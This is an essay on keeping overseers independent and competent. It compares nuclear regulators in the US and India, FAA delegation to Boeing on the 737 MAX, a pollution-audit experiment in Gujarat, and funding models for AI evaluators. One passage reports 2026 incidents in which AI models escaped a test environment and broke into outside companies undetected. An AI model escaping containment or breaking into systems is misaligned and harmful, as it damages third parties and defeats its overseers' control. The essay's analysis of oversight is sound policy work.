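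Another, more practical argument in the ruling against independent agencies is that officials who are free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. The danger is real, as Congress showed when it kept pressing the US offshore regulator for more drilling. But that is a reason to protect overseers from both the president and Congress, and the ruling removes one of the main protections that Congress could give them.

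The Court did not decide whether NRC commissioners can be removed without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the ruling addressed only the Federal Trade Commission, but that similar protections elsewhere now "appear to be on precarious legal footing". The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) concludes that the ruling extends to the NRC, and the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies at risk. They are probably right, because the NRC writes and enforces binding rules, the kinds of power that the Court considered executive. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception because of its link to the country's earliest national banks, and the NRC has no such history.

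Congress cannot restore the protection by passing another law, because the ruling rests on the Constitution, which also overrides treaties in American courts. Under the general rules of treaty law, however, a state's domestic law does not excuse it from its international obligations. The United States would therefore still owe other states an "effective separation" even if its Constitution ruled out one of the usual ways to achieve it.

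Some safeguards remain. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), law professors Rowell and Mathews write that the NRC must still ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, regardless of the president's wishes. Courts can overturn a licence that breaks this duty, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But courts usually act after the NRC has granted the licence, and generalist judges are poorly equipped to assess a reactor's safety analysis. Rowell and Mathews also look to insurers, because federal law requires nuclear operators to carry private cover. They expect premiums to rise for companies that cannot show careful risk analysis.

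Rowell and Mathews think the probability of a nuclear accident is now higher than before the ruling, unless other institutions do more. An increase is plausible because, in the *d × r × a* model from earlier, a commissioner who fears dismissal is less likely to report a problem frankly (*r*), and a president who can replace commissioners has more control over what follows (*a*). They do not estimate the size of the increase, which depends on how often presidents fire commissioners and for what purposes. Hanson's firing shows that the threat of dismissal is real, but nothing in the public record links it to a particular safety decision.

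At a review meeting, American officials could truthfully report that the NRC is a separate agency that has its own staff and still issues the licences. Other states could reply that the president directs the department that promotes nuclear power and can probably dismiss the regulators too. The convention gives them no way to decide which of these facts matters more.

### India's new statute

The Indian government created its nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, in 1983 by executive order rather than by an act of parliament. The board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the Department of Atomic Energy, which built and ran the country's reactors through its own companies. The same official was therefore responsible for promoting, operating and regulating nuclear power. India joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 2005 without changing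 this. In 1994, A. Gopalakrishnan chaired the convention's drafting committee while heading India's regulator, and he later became a prominent critic of the regulator's dependence on the government.

In December 2025 parliament passed the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which replaces India's main nuclear law of 1962 and its liability law of 2010. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill*, the act gives the board "statutory recognition" and lets private companies take a limited part in nuclear power. The president has assented to the act, which will take effect once the government announces a date in the official gazette.

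A statute gives the board some security, because a government can revoke its own order without the legislature's approval, as the US Interior Department did when it reversed its split of the offshore regulator. The statute should also help the board deal with private operators, who are more likely than a state company to challenge its orders in court. But legal recognition does not make a regulator independent. Whether the board meets the convention's requirement of "effective separation" depends on who chooses its members, who sets its budget and whether the Department of Atomic Energy can still give it instructions. If the department keeps those powers, the act will have written the board's existing dependence into law.

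The government also describes the act as a step towards its target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. The target is compatible with the convention, which leaves energy policy to each state. But it means the board will begin work under the new law with many more reactors to license and a government that wants them quickly.

### The nearest rules for AI

Two legal texts contain comparable duties for AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU's AI Act, also of 2024, requires every member state to name authorities to apply it. The table compares the two texts' clauses on oversight bodies with the nuclear ones.

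| | Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 8 | Euratom directive, Article 5 | Council of Europe AI convention, Article 26 | EU AI Act, Article 70 (as adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Effective separation of functions | Effective independence from undue influence | Overseers act independently and impartially | Authorities act independently, impartially and without bias |
| Separation from promoters | Required | Required, with a ban on taking their instructions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
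| Money | Adequate | Own budget, which the regulator manages | Necessary resources | Adequate, with regular reports to the Commission |
| Expertise | Adequate competence and staff | Enough qualified and experienced staff | Necessary expertise | Staff with an in-depth understanding of AI and other named fields |
| Conflicts of interest | Not mentioned | Procedures required | Not mentioned | Members must avoid conduct incompatible with their duties |
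| Publishing without clearance | Not mentioned | Required, with exceptions such as security | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The AI texts require overseers to be independent but do not specify from which bodies. A government could give AI oversight to an office in the ministry that tries to attract AI companies and subsidises their data centres, then argue that its officials decide impartially. Under the nuclear texts, it would at least have to explain how it kept the two functions apart. The difference is partly historical. When governments wrote the nuclear convention, they already knew of agencies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, that had both promoted and regulated the same industry, whereas most countries had no AI regulator of any kind in 2024.

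The AI Act is more specific about expertise than either nuclear text. It lists the subjects that an authority's staff must understand, including data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and requires member states to report every two years on their authorities' money and staff. These requirements do not cover oversight of the most capable general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces the rules for those models.

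The two AI texts differ in enforcement much as the nuclear ones do. The Commission can sue an EU member that fails to set up a proper authority. States that join the Council of Europe convention report to a conference of its members and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The Euratom directive requires governments to invite foreign experts to review their nuclear regulators, but neither Article 26 nor Article 70 requires this for AI overseers.

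## What separation costs in expertise and information

The nuclear texts call for governments to have regulators that are both independent and competent. Moving an overseer away from the operator can make it more independent but less competent, because much of what it needs to know stays with the operator.

An engineer who works for an operator hears about an odd test result the day it happens and knows which colleague to ask. After moving to a regulator, the same engineer reads a summary that the operator wrote months later. At Hamaoka, Japan's reviewers saw only the earthquake waves that Chubu Electric chose to submit. Skills also fade when people stop doing the work they judge, and government pay scales make it hard for a regulator to attract replacements.

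### How much knowledge an overseer can afford to lose

In the earlier *d × r × a* model, distance tends to lower *d*, the chance that the overseer finds a flaw, and raise *r*, the chance of an honest report. In the following example, the numbers are invented and *a*, the chance that a report changes the decision, stays the same.

An insider who finds 80% of the flaws (*d* = 0.8) and honestly reports 40% of those (*r* = 0.4) reveals 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 of all the flaws. An outsider with *r* = 0.9 needs a *d* above 0.32 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.36, to do better. The outsider can therefore be less than half as good at finding flaws and still reveal more of them.

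The answer changes a good deal with the insider's honesty:

| Insider's *r* (with *d* = 0.8) | Flaws the insider reports | *d* that an outsider with *r* = 0.9 must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

If insiders are already fairly frank, an outsider has to know the system nearly as well as they do to improve on their judgment. Separation is more worthwhile where pressure has kept staff from speaking up, as at NASA before the Columbia disaster.

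These averages can hide poor detection of the flaws that matter most. Suppose half of all flaws are visible on inspection, like a missing bolt, and half are buried in the design. An outsider who finds 0.7 of the visible flaws and 0.1 of the buried ones has an average *d* of 0.4, which is above the break-even point. But that outsider reports only 0.09 of the buried flaws, against the insider's 0.32. If buried flaws cause the disasters, switching to the outsider makes the system more dangerous, even though more flaws are reported overall. But buried flaws are often the most expensive to fix, so insiders may be least willing to report them. If the insider's *r* for those flaws were 0.1, the insider and the outsider would report about the same share of them.

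### Deputising the operator's staff

Regulators have often tried to combine the insider's knowledge with the outsider's honesty by delegating checks to the operator's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has done this for more than 50 years, and other countries' aviation authorities do it too. The fullest account of how delegation went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

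The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), contributed to both crashes. A fault in a single sensor could make MCAS push the nose down, and pilots did not know the software was there.

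Under the FAA's older form of delegation, the agency appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA created a programme that delegated to whole organisations. Boeing then chose and managed about 1,500 representatives of its own, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This spared the FAA a lot of questions, but it also meant that Boeing paid, supervised and instructed the people who checked, on the government's behalf, the aircraft it was selling.

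The programme was meant to free the FAA to concentrate on new or safety-critical designs. In 2013 the FAA delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent, including the safety documents for MCAS, which it had at first kept.

A higher figure that people often quote, 96 per cent, comes from an FAA official who told the New York Times that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify that share of its own work, according to Gizmodo. The House committee cites a similar estimate by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, based on FAA data, that four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft that year. Both figures describe the general volume of work in 2018, a year after the FAA certified the MAX. They also count activities without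 weighting them by importance, so a routine check on a seat fitting may count as much as a safety analysis of the flight controls. The 94 per cent figure also includes three manufacturers other than Boeing. A high share of delegated work can't explain the crashes by itself, since US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the programme was in full use.

### What Boeing's representatives knew

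The committee found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something important about the MAX and the FAA did not hear it from them.

In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, another representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that no requirement had been violated. Several representatives also knew that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. None of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

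In the model's terms, *d* was high, since the insiders had noticed the danger, but *r* was low. Fear may explain part of this. In a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In its list of findings, the committee states this more strongly, reporting that 39 per cent had experienced such pressure. But in the repeated-activation case the representative did speak up, and colleagues explained the worry away. People can also fail to report a flaw because colleagues have honestly persuaded them that it isn't one.

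The FAA office that oversaw Boeing could do little to make up for this. An international review team commissioned by the FAA counted 45 staff there, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer. Two technical staff covered each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some were new to the work. In 2015, the inspector general had found that the FAA's checks on delegated organisations often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors. In an internal FAA survey after the crashes, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

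More staff would not have solved every problem. Boeing did not tell the FAA's oversight office when it redesigned MCAS in March 2016, but FAA staff who took part in the flight tests knew about the redesign and didn't tell the offices responsible for certification and pilot training. In other cases, such as the MAX's rudder cables, the FAA's own experts found a problem and senior managers overruled them. Hiring more experts does not fix this kind of failure, which is a failure of *a*.

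### Judging people when the machine is too complex

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that some of this delegation is unavoidable. His *Trust and Technology* (2010), written before the MAX crashes, uses aircraft certification to examine why regulators delegate so much. He reasons that no test programme can reproduce everything that will happen to an aircraft in service, so somebody must judge which tests matter, how closely laboratory conditions match those in flight, and whether a strange result is important. People acquire that judgement by working on the technology, and it is hard to convey in writing.

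A regulator that doesn't build aircraft cannot fully check the engineers' judgement, but it can assess whether they are competent and trustworthy. Downer thinks regulators of complex technology end up doing this because they cannot judge the technology itself. On this view, heavy delegation is not proof of regulatory capture, since even an honest and well-funded regulator would have to delegate.

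The MAX supports part of his argument. If the FAA's real job was to decide whom to trust, the 2005 programme made that job harder, because Boeing took over choosing the representatives and the FAA lost much of its regular contact with them. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times, which the committee cites, that under the old one they would have lost their livelihood if they had made decisions the FAA would not have made. The engineer may have overstated that threat, since the FAA once took more than three years to drop a designee whose work worried it.

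Outsiders could have understood the most important facts about MCAS. One was a pilot's 10-second response time, which was in a test record. The international review team thought that FAA technical staff who knew the details of MCAS would probably have spotted its potential to overpower the other flight controls. At Hamaoka, rerunning the company's model could likewise have exposed the biased selection. Outsiders may miss a machine's flaws because they have not seen the test results, rather than because it is too complex for them.

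### The reform law and what the FAA has handed back

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee dates to 27 December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the people companies choose as representatives, forbids company managers to interfere with their work and protects their direct contact with the FAA. These provisions fit Downer's account quite well, because they restore some of the regulator's ability to judge people. Two years earlier, Congress had moved in the opposite direction with the FAA's reauthorisation act. A former FAA lawyer said that act had "mandated regulatory capture", in a New York Times interview quoted in Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019). The FAA had certified the MAX before the reauthorisation act passed, so that act cannot explain the aircraft's approval.

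In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to HSToday, the auditors also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure its representatives were adequately independent. The auditors were unsure whether the FAA's oversight could identify future risks.

Each newly built aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a travel blog post, reports that officials tried to return the task to Boeing in August 2023, and that the inspector general later faulted them for having no objective criteria. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX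 in flight, and the FAA kept the task.

The FAA (2025) renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years from June 2025. That September it began a trial in which Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the final certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that both sides' inspections had produced comparable findings on production quality over eight months, and that its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of production.

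The eight-month trial was a better test than most delegations get, but it could not reveal much about rare defects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FAA inspectors miss a serious defect on 1 aircraft in 1,000, Boeing's inspectors do so on 2 in 1,000, and each group certifies 200 aircraft. The chance that neither group misses any is about 55 per cent, so the trial would often show no difference even though Boeing's inspectors were twice as likely to miss a defect. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results.

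The argument about inspectors' time is stronger. According to View from the Wing, FAA staff were signing for every new MAX when the panel blew out, so a government inspector had presumably certified that one too. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft may have little chance of finding a fault behind a wall panel. An FAA inspector on the assembly line might have a higher *d*, even if Boeing signs the last form. The decision also does not change how new designs are approved, the stage at which MCAS got through.

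### Who has the expertise in AI

Staff at frontier AI companies do most of the safety checking on their employers' systems, as the FAA's delegates do, but nobody has appointed the companies' staff to act for the public. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues for a bill that would create a market of private bodies, licensed by government, to verify AI developers' safety measures. Freedman and Hadfield accept that most of the relevant expertise sits inside the companies. But they say that outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and some cybersecurity firms already have much of what is needed, and that the missing piece is a system that requires and rewards their work. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes the idea.

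The government bodies started with very different budgets. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. These starting budgets are not a good guide to what the institutes can do in 2026. But if a specialist costs $300,000 a year, an assumption made for illustration, the full $10 million would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing.

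Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated that a public body might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. They based this on comparisons with other regulated industries and called it a rough first approximation. Japan's nuclear regulator has more than 1,000 staff, so hundreds would not be excessive. Headcount alone may overstate an overseer's expertise, since only a few of the 24 engineers in the FAA's office for Boeing had long experience.

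Experts are scarce as well as expensive, and AI companies, institutes and private evaluators all want to hire the same few. People who can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do can usually earn more at an AI company than at a public body. Those who join an overseer from a company bring recent knowledge, but also friendships with former colleagues and perhaps a wish to go back.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions between industry and audit work. Such a rule should raise *r* but can lower *d*, and in AI the loss may be quick because models and testing methods change within months. In an invented example, a researcher leaving a company can find 0.7 of flaws (*d*) and, because of old loyalties, would report 0.6 of those (*r*), so 0.42 of all flaws would be reported. If a year's wait raised *r* to 0.8 but lowered *d* to 0.5, the share would be 0.40,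 slightly worse than with no rule. A shorter wait, or a ban only on auditing the former employer, might keep more of the benefit. Japan's rule for staff on loan to its nuclear regulator works in this narrower way.

If auditors must spend a year without work before joining a company, young researchers who expect to want a company job later may never join an auditor. Disclosure of financial ties, which Brundage and colleagues also want to make mandatory, deters fewer recruits, but it only helps if somebody reads the disclosures and acts on them.

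### What outsiders notice

Insiders may know more, as this comparison has assumed so far, but they also share assumptions that outsiders may not. Boeing's staff assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS in time, and kept assuming this after one of the company's own pilots did not. NASA's managers had seen so much foam come off fuel tanks that they stopped treating it as alarming. Officials outside Japan Atomic Power noticed that the company had rewritten its rock descriptions.

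Two sets of AI incidents that companies disclosed in July 2026 give mixed evidence. In one, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Freedman and Hadfield report that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity and that OpenAI says it noticed too. In the other, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, and it found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Anthropic had missed the break-ins despite having the logs, but the three companies had missed them too, so being outside did not help without the right records.

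Outside reviewers also have a poor record in some of the older cases. The advisory panel that examined NASA's contract with its main shuttle operator in 1996 saw no unacceptable risk. Most of the insights into the Boeing 737 MAX came from outsiders who wrote after the crashes, when they knew which system to study. There is therefore fairly good evidence that outsiders notice different things, but less that they notice them in time.

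### Public, private or mixed overseers

If insiders' knowledge and outsiders' distance each help catch some flaws, the work has to be divided between them. Stein and colleagues compared nine US auditing regimes, including those for civil aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and a failure could badly hurt third parties. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check companies' governance and security and run the tests that only need a model's outputs.

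Their study describes who does the checking in each industry, but does not measure how well it works. They class aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved in every step. The FAA is legally responsible for certification, yet by its own data manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their aircraft. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if the law makes it responsible for sensitive tests without giving it the staff to run them.

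Brundage and colleagues put more weight on private auditors, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on governments alone for technical skill and speed. They suggest that several auditors could form a consortium when one lacks the expertise. A cybersecurity firm and a biology group could then each work on what they know. But unless one partner is responsible for the whole audit, a consortium could repeat the FAA's problem with MCAS, in which one office knew about the redesign and the offices that needed to know did not.

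Brundage and colleagues propose that policymakers create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, to keep the private auditors honest and competent. That body would judge people more than machines, which by Downer's argument is a reasonable job for it. But it would need enough specialists to tell a careful audit of an AI system from a careless one. Without them, it would probably find errors in the paperwork, as the FAA's overseers often did at the manufacturers.

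## Who pays the overseer

Whoever pays for a skilled overseer often also chooses the overseer and can replace one whose findings are unwelcome. NASA's shuttle programme had some of this power over the agency's safety experts because it paid for their time from its own budget. Other payment arrangements give the power to somebody else or divide it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
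|---|---|---|---|
| The operator hires an auditor | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| A regulator charges fees set by law | Legislature or government | Operators | Legislature or government |
| A levy fills a common pool | Whoever runs the pool | Operators jointly | Whoever runs the pool |
| Government pays | Government | Taxpayers | Government |
| Philanthropy pays | The evaluator, if the operator agrees | Donors | Donors, or an operator that refuses access |
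| An insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, though the operator may change insurers |

### Rating agencies, fees and levies

Credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known failure of the first arrangement. Banks that bundled mortgages and other debts into securities chose and paid the agency that graded those securities, and could try a competitor if they disliked the grade. Many top-graded securities lost most of their value when borrowers stopped repaying.

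*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how payment affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang found that, within one rating agency, the team monitoring existing securities made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with new business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so the agency was selling ratings that were less accurate than its own internal assessments. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

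In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies under which issuers had to pay them upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it still chose the agency.

Fees set by law break the link between payment and findings, because the operator must pay no matter what the overseer concludes. Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it licenses, through annual fees and hourly charges for reviews. A power company that dislikes an inspector's report can't hire a different commission. But Congress still sets the budget each year, so the fees protect taxpayers more than they protect the regulator from politicians.

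A levy is similar but goes into a common pool. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates them and sets fines. Listed companies fund it through a levy based on their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, approves its budget. But the levy pays only for the oversight of auditors. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, and Congress did not adopt a proposal, backed by three former heads of the commission, to make companies change auditors regularly.

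*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a fund run by an independent non-profit that would choose and pay the assessors, so no developer would have a contract with its own assessor. A voluntary fund could still be fragile, because a few large developers would probably supply most of the money and any of them could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, though developers could still lobby over who runs the fund.

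When government funds the overseer directly, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute, the overseer needs no money from the industry but depends on ministers and legislators. They may let its budget stagnate, as happened to the US offshore regulator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most evidence on the effects of who pays the overseer comes from comparing industries that differ in many other ways. Duflo and colleagues instead ran an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, changing who chose and paid the auditors for some plants but not others.

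A court had required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution board. Under the rules, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm for false reports. But the board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

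In 2009 the researchers drew up a list of 633 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to fall under the scheme, and randomly chose half of them in each region for new rules. They then applied the same eligibility test to both halves, which left 473 plants. The new rules lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
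- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

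The colleges also repeated some readings at the plants that still hired their own auditors, and found those audits very unreliable. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where a false number would attract little attention.

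Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Firms that audited plants in both groups in the same year reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The pollution board's penalties help to explain this pattern, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10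 per cent where the excess was under half the limit. In terms of the earlier *d × r × a* model, honest reports (*r*) reduced pollution only where the board was likely to act on them (*a*).

Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because higher pay without checks would only add to a dishonest auditor's profit, and checks would deter less if plants could still seek out lenient firms. They also acknowledge that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors had the experiment run longer than two years.

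### How far Gujarat carries over

The experiment is good evidence that auditors are influenced by who hires them and whether anybody checks their work. Its method is harder to transfer to AI. Two engineers with the same instruments can measure the same chimney and get similar numbers, but no instrument can show whether an AI model would deceive its developer under the right conditions. The method works better for narrower tests, such as how often a model completes a set of hacking tasks, because a second team could rerun them on the same version of the model if the developer kept it available.

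AI oversight would also have far fewer audits to check. An auditor in Gujarat who submitted ten readings, each with a 20 per cent chance of being repeated, had about an 89 per cent chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator who made two assessments a year would have a 36 per cent chance. About two-thirds of assessments would have to be checked to deter a careless evaluator as well as in Gujarat.

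Random assignment requires overseers who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, but an AI evaluator may spend months learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. The audited company would still be unable to dismiss its auditor, which is the most useful part of the reform.

### Who pays AI's evaluators

In late 2026 the main AI evaluators had different payment arrangements, sometimes while working inside the same company. METR, a non-profit, takes no payment for its evaluations. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, among others, have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. Testing uses a lot of tokens, so the companies subsidise METR's work in kind.

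METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC (2026), compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. At the $300,000 a year per specialist assumed earlier, $71 million would pay a staff of 50 for nearly five years. METR has fewer than 50 staff, so it probably now needs people more than money.

METR also says it takes no money from AI companies' executives, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). A rule about money does not cover friendships or shared opinions. Philanthropic money can also bias an evaluator towards alarm, since the donors are presumably already worried about AI.

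Anthropic has begun paying an evaluator directly. On 18 September 2026 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will supply embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside Anthropic. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic was criticising its own arrangement while announcing it.

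Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture earns money by helping companies deploy AI, and Anthropic presented its knowledge of how businesses use the technology as an advantage. But a firm that sells AI projects has little to gain from telling its customers that a leading model is unsafe.

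On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. According to AFP, its minimum conditions are that an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, should not have "other significant commercial business" with one, and should not accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture and Anthropic's joint business group appears to break the second condition. A flat fee from Anthropic to Accenture could satisfy the third, but payment can still come to depend on findings if the developer decides each year whether to renew the contract.

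Accenture's size may help, because a large firm has a reputation to protect and could survive losing one client. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about markets with a few big auditors, but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

Anthropic also plans to work with several evaluators under different funding arrangements. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports talks with METR and others about trials that the evaluators would fund themselves. Outsiders could compare the answers of a paid evaluator and a self-funded one, much as Strobl and Xia compared the rating agencies, but only if Anthropic gives both the same question.

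OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The letter's ban on ownership would not cover an evaluator that hoped to be bought, although a harsh report might cost that evaluator's owners more than a lost fee would cost an auditor.

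### Weil's case for insurers

Several proposals, including the bill that Freedman and Hadfield support, would have governments license private verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which developers would choose and pay. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that these proposals would repeat the rating agencies' mistake. He expects developers to pick the most lenient verifier, so that competition would lower standards. He thinks the problem is worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, because the developer then needs to do only enough to earn it.

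Supporters of the idea reply that the government can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Freedman, whose non-profit, Fathom, wrote model legislation for IVOs, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Weil answers that to spot lenient verdicts, a public body would need technical expertise and independence from powerful companies. If governments could reliably provide both, he argues, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

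The evidence from Gujarat partly supports each side. Auditors there already risked losing their certification, but hardly anybody checked their work, and nearly a third of their readings were false. The colleges made a large difference by repeating only one reading in five. A licensing body would need enough experts to check a sample of the verifiers' work, a much smaller task than verifying everything itself. Weil's objection is strongest against a licensing office that only reads the reports it receives.

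Weil would make developers carry liability insurance instead. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and neither task requires it to judge whether a model is safe. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do it, before setting a premium and conditions. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the customer if it charged too much.

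Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want it to be safe. But AI can harm people who never chose to use it, such as a company whose systems a rogue model breaks into. The US Air Force has the same kind of stake in the Aerospace Corporation's reviews of its rockets as the fire insurers had in the early tests.

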